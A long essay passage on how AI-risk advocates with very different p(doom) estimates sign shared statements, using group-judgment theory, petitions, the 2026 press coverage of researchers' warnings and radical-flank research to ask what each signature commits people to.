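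The post's writer, who thinks we are pretty likely to die unless politics changes a great deal, wants advocates to say what else they want when they ask people to agree to a simple statement. The writer thinks MIRI has done this fairly consistently, even admitting that it would be willing to go to war over illegal data centres, but that other groups sometimes have not.

The people who discuss AI risk on LessWrong and social media are not a group that can adopt a position. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, puts internet chat groups in the same class as people who speak the same language. Members of such groups share something that affects how they behave toward one another, but it doesn't lead them to pursue a shared purpose. LessWrong's readers vote on posts, but nobody takes a high score to mean that LessWrong has endorsed a claim. The reply that different people hold different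 probabilities works best for a crowd like this, because the crowd has no view of its own to contradict.

Someone could still create such a crowd on purpose. The post on distributed argumentation includes a mischievous exercise in which the reader invents a bold claim and a safe one that both help their cause, then makes sure that the believers in each gather in the same places. The believers would sincerely disagree, and only the person who brought them together would be acting underhandedly.

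### An accusation that is hard to disprove

An outsider can't easily tell an honest crowd from one that somebody has arranged. Kaj Sotala, in *Against accusing people of motte and bailey*, accepts that people really do play motte and bailey, but can't remember a discussion that improved when somebody said so. He imagines three groups of people who share a label. Applied to AI risk, they might look like this:

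| Group | What members say unprompted | What they say when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| A | The risk is about 10% | The risk is about 10% |
| B | Doom is nearly certain | Doom is nearly certain |
| C | Doom is nearly certain | Even a small risk would be enough |

Suppose a critic accuses everyone who worries about AI of playing motte and bailey. Somebody in group A replies with links to years of moderate statements. The critic answers that those statements are the motte, and links to people in group C who did what he describes. He is right about group C, which makes group A's protests sound like part of the same tactic. People rarely announce which group they belong to, so the person in group A can't show that groups A and B exist and that not everyone is secretly in group C.

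Giving each camp of advocates its own name wouldn't settle the question either. Sotala notes that the youth wings of Finnish political parties often make more radical claims than the parties themselves. He suspects that this is partly deliberate and partly because young people tend to be more radical. Outsiders can't tell how much is deliberate, which can help a party benefit from the radical claims without having to defend them.

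Moderate statements do not clear group A because they are equally likely whether or not the accusation is true. A critic who thinks there is a 30% chance that moderates are deliberately providing cover would expect plenty of moderate essays either way, so finding fifty should leave his estimate at 30%. To lower it, he needs evidence that would be unlikely if the two sides were cooperating. Soares's review of Carlsmith is a small piece of such evidence. If people at MIRI valued Carlsmith's 5% as a safe claim to retreat to, Soares had little reason to call it "much too low" in public. Commenters under Sotala's post suggested other tests, such as whether a moderate will disown the bold claim in front of allies.

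One commenter thought that only a person who makes both claims can be guilty of motte and bailey. Sotala doesn't go that far, because he thinks groups sometimes do it too. He quotes Alexander's observation that nobody can escape being judged along with a group just by asking to be judged alone. Sotala recommends being very cautious with the accusation, because critics who make it can end up in a position where nothing would change their minds.

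### When consistent members produce an inconsistent group

Groups that vote can contradict themselves by asserting things that cannot all be true. Suppose an organisation campaigning on AI has a board of three people, Priya, Tom and Lena. They vote on three claims: that the risk of catastrophe exceeds 50%, that a ban on superintelligence is justified only if the risk exceeds 50%, and that a ban is justified.

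| | The risk exceeds 50% | A ban is justified only if it does | A ban is justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tom | No | No | Yes |
| Lena | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

Each of them is consistent. Priya supports a ban because she thinks catastrophe is probable, and she thinks nothing less would justify one. Lena applies the same standard but has a lower estimate, so she opposes a ban. Tom also has a lower estimate than Priya, but thinks it is high enough to justify a ban. If the board adopts whatever the majority supports, it will hold that a ban requires a risk above 50%, that the risk is not above 50%, and that a ban is justified. These three positions are inconsistent, and no member holds all of them.

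List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this problem the *discursive dilemma*. Legal scholars had noticed it in courts, where a majority of judges can find that a contract was valid, a different majority can find that the defendant breached it, and yet a majority can vote that the defendant is not liable. List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered rules that work for every combination of consistent individual views, give each member equal weight and treat every proposition alike. No such rule can guarantee that the group will reach a verdict on every question, accept whatever its verdicts imply and never contradict itself.

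A group therefore has to give something up. Priya, Tom and Lena could let the chair decide. They could vote only on the risk and the standard and derive their position on the ban from those two results, but then they would oppose a ban that two of the three support. Or they could require more than two-thirds support for each proposition, which is enough to prevent a contradiction among three propositions. Fewer than a third of the members could then have rejected any proposition the group accepted, so if the group accepted all three, at least one member would accept all three as well, and a consistent person can't accept three propositions that contradict one another. But each result in the table has the support of exactly two-thirds of the board, so under this rule the organisation would have no position on any of them.

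A more tempting solution is for the board to keep the ban and the standard and announce that the risk exceeds 50%, even though only Priya believes it. The organisation's positions would then be consistent, but it would be publishing an estimate to justify its policy. Critics suspect advocates of doing this, and the board could do it without any of the three changing their own estimate.

The board can avoid the problem for a while by announcing only that it supports a ban. As Pettit notes, groups often agree on a policy while their members have different reasons for it, and the group then has no official reasons that its policy could contradict. But an organisation that pursues a purpose over several years builds up a record. Pettit imagines a political party that promises in March not to raise taxes, promises in June to spend more on defence, and in September has to decide whether to spend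 more on everything else. If it takes a separate majority vote each time, its budget may not add up, even though every member voted consistently. The campaign could contradict itself in the same way by telling a parliamentary committee in March that the risk is below 50%, accepting in June that a ban would require a higher risk, and demanding a ban in September. Pettit thinks that a party that did this habitually would become a laughing stock. To stay credible, a group must often keep its later positions consistent with its earlier ones, even when a majority would now vote the other way.

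None of this applies to a crowd that adopts no positions as a group. A researcher could ask LessWrong's readers the same three questions and get the same majorities, but the bottom row of the table would then be the researcher's tally, which nobody would have asserted.

List and Pettit's result covers yes-or-no judgments, not credences. But an organisation can't reliably escape the dilemma by publishing its members' average probabilities instead, because averages can contradict one another too. Suppose one of its two forecasters thinks there is a 90% chance that somebody builds superintelligence this century and a 90% chance of catastrophe if they do, so her overall estimate of catastrophe is 81%. The other forecaster puts both chances at 10%, so his overall estimate is 1%. The organisation averages their answers and publishes a 50% chance of superintelligence, a 50% chance of catastrophe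 if it arrives, and a 41% chance of catastrophe overall. The first two numbers imply an overall chance of 25%, so the published estimates are inconsistent even though each forecaster's own estimates are consistent.

The organisation could fix this by averaging only the chance of superintelligence and the overall chance of catastrophe, then calculating the conditional estimate from those averages. Dividing 41% by 50% gives 82%, which is much closer to the pessimist's figure because she contributes most of the combined probability that superintelligence arrives. A survey report could print all three original averages without contradicting itself, since it would only be recording how two people answered, but an institute that adopted them as its own forecast would have to withdraw at least one.

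## What people commit themselves to when they sign a shared statement

When people who warn about AI speak together, they usually do so by signing a text that somebody else wrote. Few of them sit on a board that adopts forecasts. Each signer agrees to stand behind the words of the text, and a critic can fairly ask what that agreement commits them to.

Suppose the residents of a village petition their council about a dangerous junction. They might share a conclusion (the council should install traffic lights), an argument (lorries take the bend too fast to stop), a number (a 30% chance that somebody will die there within five years) or a slogan ("Lights save lives").

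A resident who signs for the conclusion has to keep supporting the lights or admit that she has changed her mind, but she isn't committed to any particular reason for wanting them. If she also signs the argument, she has to reconsider when a survey finds that the lorries keep to the speed limit. If she signs the number, she can't tell the next meeting that the chance is 3%. The slogan commits her to very little, because nobody takes it for a forecast. It can still leave passers-by more alarmed than she is, which helps her cause whether or not she intended it.

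Since 2023, people worried about AI have signed four widely reported statements and endorsed one book. None of the statements contains a probability.

### Signing a letter without accepting every line

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. The Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, argued that companies were racing to build systems nobody could understand or control, and that they should develop powerful AI only once we are confident its risks are manageable. In one paragraph it raised the risks of propaganda, lost jobs and "loss of control of our civilization". A single footnote cites both Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and a paper on the harms of language models by Emily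 Bender, a linguist who has ridiculed warnings of extinction.

To find out why experts had signed the letter, two MIT students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people for *Why They're Worried* (2023). Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. That isn't insincere, since people often sign petitions they expect to fail. But some did not want what the letter asked for. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop its work. They signed because they wanted the public or regulators to pay attention, and they expected a letter with famous names on it to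 achieve that.

Most of the people who replied did not expect an apocalypse either, and worried more about misinformation, unemployment and the power of a few companies. One exception was James Koppel, a software researcher who was extremely worried about extinction and argued that we should not pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of eradicating humanity. The 1% was a level of risk he would not tolerate rather than his estimate of the risk, and he could have signed for the same reason whether that estimate was 2% or 90%.

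Another signatory, Benjamin Rosman, said that nobody agrees with everything in a document like this, and that he signed because "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe". If many people sign for similar reasons, a signature is weak evidence that the signatory accepts any particular sentence. If a letter made ten separate claims, and each signatory had an independent 80% chance of accepting each one, only about 11% of the signatories would accept all ten.

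Struckman and Kupiec wrote their paper for a university course, nobody reviewed it, and three-quarters of the people they emailed didn't reply, so they can't tell us what share of all the signatories wanted a pause. (Even the total is unclear, because they report over 50,000 signatures within two months, while the Institute's page shows 31,810.) But their interviews show that some of the experts whose names gave the letter its authority did not support its main demand. Yudkowsky objected that the letter asked for too little, and titled his response *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*.

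### One sentence about extinction

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* avoided most of these problems by being only 22 words long. It states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that the signatories kept it short because they didn't necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. Hendrycks, who directs the Center, told the *New York Times* that a long menu of interventions would have diluted the message.

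Nearly everyone whose estimate is cited in this dispute signed the statement, including Ord, Hubinger, Christiano, Amodei, Hendrycks, Soares and Yudkowsky. Their estimates range from about 10% to near certainty, though they date from different years and concern different events. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, and so did people who want governments to stop those companies from building superintelligence.

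None of them contradicted themselves by signing, because someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and someone who puts it at 95% can both agree that it deserves priority. They also did not have to agree on how extinction would happen. Three weeks before the sentence appeared, Phillip Isola of MIT, who signed both it and the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that he worried most about countries turning AI into weapons.

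The sentence does commit its signatories to the view that AI poses a risk of extinction, but at least one of them may not have held that view. A commenter under the LessWrong post *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* asked an AI model for examples of what the security expert Bruce Schneier, another signatory, had written about extinction. According to the model's table, Schneier wrote two days after signing that he doesn't think AI poses a risk to human extinction, and that the danger is similar to pandemics and nuclear war. AI models sometimes invent quotations, but a long-time reader of Schneier's blog replied that he would have cited the same essay. Schneier may have signed because he agreed with the comparison, without giving much weight to the word "extinction".

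The organisers also described the sentence in terms that its signatories had not approved. In the headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center for AI Safety announced that scientists were warning of a "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The sentence ranks AI with nuclear war as a priority, whereas the headline compares the sizes of the two risks. In *The Precipice*, Ord had put the existential risk from nuclear war at about one in a thousand, a hundredth of his figure for AI, so he could sign the sentence without accepting the headline. The Future of Life Institute was more careful, opening its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) with a notice that the answers do not necessarily reflect the signatories' views.

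### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

People who can't agree on a theory can often agree on what to do. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an *incompletely theorised agreement*. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) recommended such agreements for AI policy and gave the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example of what these agreements have made possible. They consider them useful when people share an urgent practical problem and are unlikely to resolve their underlying dispute soon.

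Stix and Maas were writing about a different dispute, between researchers who worry about present harms such as biased algorithms and those who worry about more advanced AI. But they suggested that one possible source of it was disagreement over the "threshold of probability required before far-reaching action". The dispute over p(doom) also looks hard to resolve, since weeks of structured argument between informed opponents in 2023 hardly moved either side. Whether the problem is urgent is harder to settle without taking sides, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% may say it isn't. Stix and Maas acknowledge that recommending this kind of agreement assumes an answer to that question.

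If this defence works, people who put the risk at 10% and at 95% can sign the same demand without contradiction, because they have only claimed to agree on the conclusion. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s were influential partly because they maintained a high level of consensus on concrete policy goals, and they helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty.

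Stix and Maas also describe how these agreements fail. Parties that have not examined their disagreement may not know at what point their alliance will break down. By settling on one policy, they may cut short a conversation that would have led them both to prefer another. At worst, they agree on a principle so vague that it supports no particular policy and only hides their differences. To avoid this, Stix and Maas recommend staying close to concrete, actionable goals.

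By that standard the pause letter was a better agreement than the sentence about extinction, because a government can accept that something is a "global priority" without knowing what to do about it. But a specific demand gives people more to disagree with. Organisers who want both a long list of names and a clear demand will be tempted to accept signatures from people who don't support the demand.

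### How much disagreement a measure can bear

Some measures make sense at 10% and at 95%, and some only at 95%. Suppose AI has a probability *p* of causing a loss *L*, and that a measure costing *C* would remove a fraction *r* of that risk. The measure reduces the expected loss by *prL*, so it is worth its cost if *prL* is greater than *C*, or in other words if

*p* > *C* / (*rL*).

Let *L* be the deaths of the eight billion or so people now alive. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would lead to treatments that prevented a third of those deaths, each year of delay would result in 20 million more deaths. A four-year delay would then result in 80 million more deaths, or 1% of *L*, and a twenty-year delay in 400 million, or 5%.

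| Measure | Cost as a share of the loss | Share of the risk removed | Worth it if the risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year delay | 1% | 20% | 5% |
| Twenty-year delay | 5% | 20% | 25% |
| Twenty-year delay that researchers use well | 5% | 60% | 8.3% |
| Six-month pause that changes almost nothing | 0.125% | 0.1% | 125% |

Someone who puts the risk at 10% and someone who puts it at 95% can both support the four-year delay. If the twenty-year delay removes just 20% of the risk, only the person who puts the risk at 95% can support it. If researchers would solve most of the problem in those twenty years, both can sign. So how well a measure works matters as much as what people give up for it, and an organiser who wants moderate signatories for a demanding policy needs to persuade them that it would work.

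The six-month pause in the last row would be worth it only if the probability of doom were above 100%, so nobody who accepts that row's assumptions should support it. A person close to certain of doom can therefore reject a pause that a moderate supports. The moderate may think six months would remove 20% of the risk, which would make the pause worth it at any probability of doom above about 0.6%.

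This calculation compares each measure with doing nothing, when the real alternative may be a less burdensome measure that works almost as well. It assumes that a delay can't make things worse, though it might if careful developers stopped and reckless ones carried on. It also counts every life equally, without considering who bears the burden. A person with a disease that AI might have cured could object to a delay even if it saved lives in expectation, and many people think governments shouldn't impose a burden like that on the basis of a subjective probability.

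Counting future generations changes the result most. Bostrom's smaller estimate of the number of people who could still live on Earth was 10¹⁶. If extinction means losing all of those lives, a twenty-year delay that results in 400 million deaths and removes 20% of the risk is worth it whenever the risk exceeds one in five million. That is below the one-in-a-million line that Lewis drew for Pascalian reasoning. Somebody could therefore sign a demand for a long ban even if she thinks doom is very unlikely, so readers can't infer her probability from her signature.

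### A ban and a brake

The Future of Life Institute made a demand of this stronger kind on 22 October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports building it. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) lists Hinton, the broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the actor Stephen Fry among the first signatories. The institute has since counted 134,015 signatures.

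Many signatories may have no p(doom) at all. A short paragraph of context published with the statement mentions concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to "even potential human extinction", so a trade unionist could sign to protect jobs. Hinton has given two estimates, but a reader can't tell from his signature whether he would also support a prohibition at the lower one.

For people who sign because they fear extinction, much depends on how long the prohibition would last, and the Institute set no date. The condition for lifting it partly reconciles signatories who hold different probabilities. If the danger turns out to be small, scientists may be able to show that within a few years, and the ban would then end early with little lost. A signatory who puts the risk at 10% might reasonably expect something like the four-year delay. But scientists could also stay divided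 for decades over a technology that was in fact safe. As the years passed, that signatory would start to have reason to want the ban lifted, while one who puts the risk at 95% would not.

Employees of AI companies who signed "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, made a much smaller request. In a single sentence, they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building frontier models, and Willison (2026) later gave the total as 1,324. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed.

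Someone who opposes a slowdown today can have good reason to sign this. Suppose she puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, and a slowdown would cut the risk by a fifth but do harm equal to 5% of the loss from a catastrophe. A slowdown is then worthwhile only if the risk is above 25%. She thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that new evidence will raise her estimate to 55%, and that otherwise it will fall to 5%. At 55%, a slowdown would prevent an expected 11% of the loss, a net gain of 6% after subtracting the harm. A one-in-ten chance of that gain is worth 0.6% of the loss, or about 48 million lives, so she should accept any sacrifice up to that size to have the tools ready. This assumes that the evidence would arrive in time and that governments couldn't improvise the tools at the last minute.

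A colleague at 95% would also want the tools, but would want to use them immediately. OpenAI endorsed the request as a company, in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The company expects that "at some point in the future" AI progress may accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. The signatories do not have to agree on when that point comes, and many may think it already has.

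### Praise for a book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is different because its title is a claim about how likely catastrophe is. Yudkowsky and Soares do not mean it quite literally, since they put humanity's chance of survival at around 0.5% to 2%, as thezvi notes in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*. Still, a person who recommends the book is recommending an argument that catastrophe is nearly certain, under a title that also works as a slogan.

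The recommendations collected in *All Praise for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* commit their writers to very different things. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House adviser on arms control, accepts that the book makes a compelling case that artificial general intelligence would "almost certainly" annihilate humanity. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, is "skeptical that the current trajectory of AI development will lead to human extinction", though he says this may be a failure of imagination. Suzanne Spaulding, a former homeland security official, tells readers they need not agree with the book's prediction or its prescriptions. Schneier calls the book sober and thinks sceptics and believers both need to understand its arguments.

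Only one of the recommendations contains a percentage, and a hurried reader could mistake it for a p(doom). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is 70% confident that the reader will one day grudgingly admit that we should have listened to Yudkowsky and Soares. He could believe that and have a p(doom) well above or below 70%.

A member of the book's team said in the comments under *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* that, apart from the usual allies, they had mostly approached people whose endorsement they thought would help, and that they had expected Schneier, Shanahan, Spaulding and others to dislike the book. That makes the praise more impressive than praise from friends. The endorsements are still selected, however, and another commenter pointed out that a publisher can approach many people and print only the favourable answers, whereas a job applicant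 has few former managers to choose from as references. Someone else involved with the book reported that some other readers with established views on AI had found it "compelling but not wholly convincing" and preferred not to say so in public.

One commenter thought that the endorsements were powerful because the book's title was so stark, and that respected figures endorsing a book with a vague, inoffensive title would have caused much less concern. This is probably right, and it means that Shanahan's name helps to make near certainty respectable even though he doubts it. He has been open about his doubts, but someone who sees his name in a list of endorsers without reading his whole paragraph won't know about them.

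### Where the disagreement matters

Disagreement among the signatories of a shared statement matters if learning what they believe would change a reader's decision about whether to accept it. It clearly doesn't matter for the sentence about extinction. A minister deciding whether the subject deserves her attention doesn't need to know which signatories put the risk at 10% and which at 95%. But she would need to know if somebody cited the same names in support of a twenty-year ban, because those at 10% ought to oppose it on the less hopeful assumptions about what a ban would achieve. The disagreement doesn't matter for the request to prepare a brake either, at least until a government has to decide whether to use it.

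The call to prohibit superintelligence is harder to judge. It conceals little that matters to a reader who expects scientists to reach a consensus within a few years, but a great deal that matters to one who expects them to take decades. The pause letter fails the test, though its signatories' p(doom)s have little to do with why. Baeza-Yates and Perilli signed it without wanting a pause, and a legislator who took every signature as a request for one might well have wanted to know that before voting.

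The list of people who praised the book is good evidence that serious people think its argument deserves consideration. But the list doesn't show that they disagree about how likely AI is to kill everyone, and critics of AI risk advocates care most about that disagreement. If an advocate presents the list as evidence that these people think everyone will die, the audience needs to know whether each of them puts the probability nearer 10% or 95%.

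## How audiences receive conflicting warnings

An advocate who hides a disagreement does more harm if the audience ends up believing something false. Most people never read the original statements and learn about them from headlines, so some of their mistakes may come from journalists. In September 2026 several AI researchers issued warnings within two days, and we can compare what they wrote with what the public then read.

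### Four warnings in two days

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI working on the early stages of training AI models. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and added his own estimate of over 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising AI systems, also gave a warning. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes all three. The next day, as he joined OpenAI's board, Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes that phrase.

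| | What might happen | Probability | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | None given ("could") | The end of the decade |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Over 10% | Within ten years, so by September 2036 |
| Marks | Extinction or something similarly bad | None given ("could") | The next few years |
| Christiano | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | 4%, rising to 15% | One year, rising to three |

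These statements are compatible. If half of such losses of control ended in extinction, Christiano's 15% would imply a 7.5% chance of extinction within three years, and the chance over ten years could easily pass 10%. Coxon and Marks wrote only that AI "could" kill everyone, which is consistent with almost any probability. But the four researchers were describing different events with different deadlines, and the coverage left out much of that detail.

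Axios summed up the three posts from Anthropic as a warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". That was Coxon's deadline, and the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) fairly summarised his post as a warning about 2030. Hubinger's deadline was "within the next decade". Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) quoted those words, but a few lines later restated them as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be about a 4% chance by the end of 2030, so her version more than doubles his estimate. The headline of Williamson's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* (2026) makes the opposite mistake, putting Coxon's deadline several years too late.

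Chivers's headline presents Christiano as reaffirming a warning of human extinction, but the risk Christiano called "meaningful" was that we would lose control of superintelligence. He wrote that most people could die if that happened.

The probability also changed in the retelling. Hubinger had said over 10%, but Scribner (2026) wrote in another Axios article, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. Somebody who read both articles that day could have thought the researchers had made an alarming claim and then retreated to a trivial one, when only the journalist's paraphrase had changed. A critic who uses press reports to show that advocates switch between claims should therefore check the original words.

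Hubinger was partly responsible for the confusion about dates, because he began his reply by saying that Coxon was correct and didn't point out that his own deadline was about six years later. He was more careful about present-day systems. GDN Online reports that he called the risk from existing models "low" and worried about what AI might become if it began to improve itself. Many readers will have seen the 10% without that qualification.

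Readers could also lose track of who was speaking. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport found the replies to Coxon more shocking than the resignation. His title attributes a threat to the company, although Hubinger had introduced his estimate with "I personally think".

Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he hears the same people express fear in private. If he is right, the public hears the milder version, which is the reverse of what critics usually allege. However, he named nobody, and a person can be frightened of a 10% risk and still describe it calmly. His post gives researchers a claim to investigate, but it doesn't establish that anyone gave two different estimates.

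### Objections to the number itself

Several critics thought that Hubinger should not have given a number. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026), an engineer who builds AI infrastructure argues that a stated probability implies both expertise and evidence. He writes that journalists who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic assume it is an expert estimate, although Hubinger only graduated from college in 2019. Shendruk calls such figures a hunch "with a percent sign". She also thinks they distract people from harms that AI is already causing, such as fraud with faked videos. One public database lists over 1,600 incidents of this kind of fraud.

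Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* illustrates Gold's worry. Beneath the headline, the site jokes that the figure is slightly lower than the New York Jets' chances of reaching the playoffs. The joke compares the odds for a football team, which plays a season every year, with the odds of an event that has never happened.

Axios suggests that people inside and outside AI companies hear the same number differently. To insiders, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. To almost everyone else it sounds like a safety warning, as if Boeing's head of safety had told passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. The outsiders' reaction is reasonable, because somebody who arrives at 10% by being very unsure still thinks the chance is one in ten, and should be as alarmed as the passengers.

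Gold wants researchers to explain how things could go wrong and leave out the probability. That would avoid false precision, but it would make disagreements harder to see. Without numbers, an advocate at 10% and an advocate at 95% could both write that AI "could kill all humans", and readers could not tell their views apart. Lina Khan, after all, described herself as an optimist and then put the risk at about 15%. It would be better to give the number and say what it is based on. Christiano did this when he explained that his figures expressed his own beliefs and did not come from a precise model.

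Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Shendruk treats the spread of estimates as a reason to doubt all of them. But she would probably have doubted a consensus just as much, because she also says that combining experts' predictions merely turns many baseless numbers into one.

An AI reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that posts like Coxon's do a different harm by leaving the public anxious and unsure what to do next. Some of that anxiety is justified if the warnings are right, and it would exist even if every researcher had given the same figure.

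### When an extreme faction helps a moderate one

Disagreement might also help a coalition. A person who puts the risk at 10% can seem reasonable next to somebody who is certain of doom. Sociologists call a movement's more extreme faction its *radical flank*, and a change it causes in support for the moderates a *radical flank effect*. The effect can be negative if people blame the moderates for their association with the radicals.

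Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested whether a radical group changes support for a moderate one. They ran two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about the climate, with 2,772 Americans in total. Participants first read about an invented activist group. The researchers randomly varied whether its aims were moderate or radical, and separately whether its tactics were moderate or radical. In the climate experiment, the moderate aim was to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, and the radical aim was to end all fossil fuel use within a year. The moderate tactics were marches and teach-ins, while the radical ones included damaging companies' property and throwing stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and said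 how much they supported it.

Support for the moderate group was higher when the other group had used radical tactics. The average rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal rights experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a hundred-point scale in the climate one. Both increases are about 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the distribution to about the 56th percentile. Participants also saw the moderate group as less radical by comparison and identified with it more.

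Radical aims made almost no difference to support for the moderates. Average support changed by less than a twentieth of a point on the first scale and about half a point on the second, and neither change was statistically significant. Participants could tell the aims apart, since in the climate experiment they rated the radical ones 66 out of 100 for radicalness and the moderate ones 40. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public learns more from activists' actions than from their words, because activists can choose their words to make a good impression.

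This matters for AI because Ord and Yudkowsky differ in their beliefs and in the policies they want from governments, and neither uses violence. The movement has had trouble over tactics. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes a threat, reportedly made by a senior member of the protest group Stop AI, that put OpenAI's San Francisco offices into lockdown. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. But the people most certain of doom mainly write books and lobby for treaties, and the experiments give little reason to expect a high p(doom) to make moderates more popular.

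Later work has made the size of the effect less certain. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, gave people invented newspaper articles about two protest groups. In a British experiment about university catering, a peaceful group gained a good deal of support when the other group was violent. In an American experiment about fracking, the violent group lost support relative to the peaceful one, but the peaceful group didn't clearly gain. Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the catering experiment with Americans and found almost no effect.

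| Experiment | People compared | Gain for the moderates, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 | 0.14 |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 | 0.14 |
| Dasch and colleagues, catering | 319 | 0.50 |
| Kane, catering | 127 | 0.03 |

Kane's sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. The margin of error runs from about −0.3 to 0.4, which excludes the 0.50 that Dasch and colleagues found but includes 0.14. Kane would have needed about 1,600 people to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.14.

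Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* offers some evidence from outside the laboratory. It reports surveys of 1,415 British adults before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, London's orbital motorway. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group. Exposure to news of the blockade was not randomised, so people who followed it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Social Change Lab also saw signs of polarisation, and thought the effect might work best in large movements where people can clearly tell radicals from moderates.

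Simpson and colleagues similarly expect a larger benefit when moderates openly distance themselves from the radicals, and a smaller benefit, or even a loss, when opponents persuade the public that the two are one group. Researchers in Austria tested the first prediction with about 1,400 people. When a moderate climate group distanced itself from another group, support for the moderates was 0.48 standard deviations higher if the other group was radical than if it was peaceful. When the moderates endorsed the other group, the gain was only 0.07 standard deviations, which could easily have been chance.

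On that evidence, a moderate who says "I think Yudkowsky is overconfident, but 10% is quite enough to worry about" is more likely to benefit from the contrast than one who praises his book without mentioning the disagreement. The September 2026 coverage, which merged the researchers' warnings, would have made any benefit less likely, because a reader who thinks they all issued the same warning can't find one of them more reasonable than another.

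### Disagreement about the facts

The groups in these experiments had different goals and methods, but the researchers did not present them as disagreeing about how bad the problem was. An advocate who gives AI a 10% chance of destroying humanity and one who gives it a 95% chance do disagree about that. The sociologist Robert Benford studied disagreements of this kind in 1993, in the nuclear disarmament movement in Austin, Texas. He separated *frame disputes*, in which activists disagree about what the problem is or what to do about it, from *frame resonance disputes*, in which they disagree about how to present it to win the most support.

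The argument between Soares and Carlsmith over probabilities is a frame dispute, a disagreement about the facts. An argument over whether to mention extinction on television would be a frame resonance dispute, a disagreement about presentation, and two people with the same p(doom) could have it. Critics who accuse advocates of oscillating confuse the two if they treat an honest difference over the facts as a difference over presentation. An advocate could make the reverse mistake by defending a choice made for its effect on the audience as a sincere difference of belief.

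Benford found that such disputes were pervasive in the Austin movement, and that they both hindered and helped it. The disputes shaped its organisations' structure, their relations with each other and how activists saw themselves. His findings make it less surprising that people who warn about AI argue so much among themselves. The findings are weaker evidence of how outsiders react, because a movement's internal disputes may never reach the public, whereas anyone can look up a list of p(doom)s.

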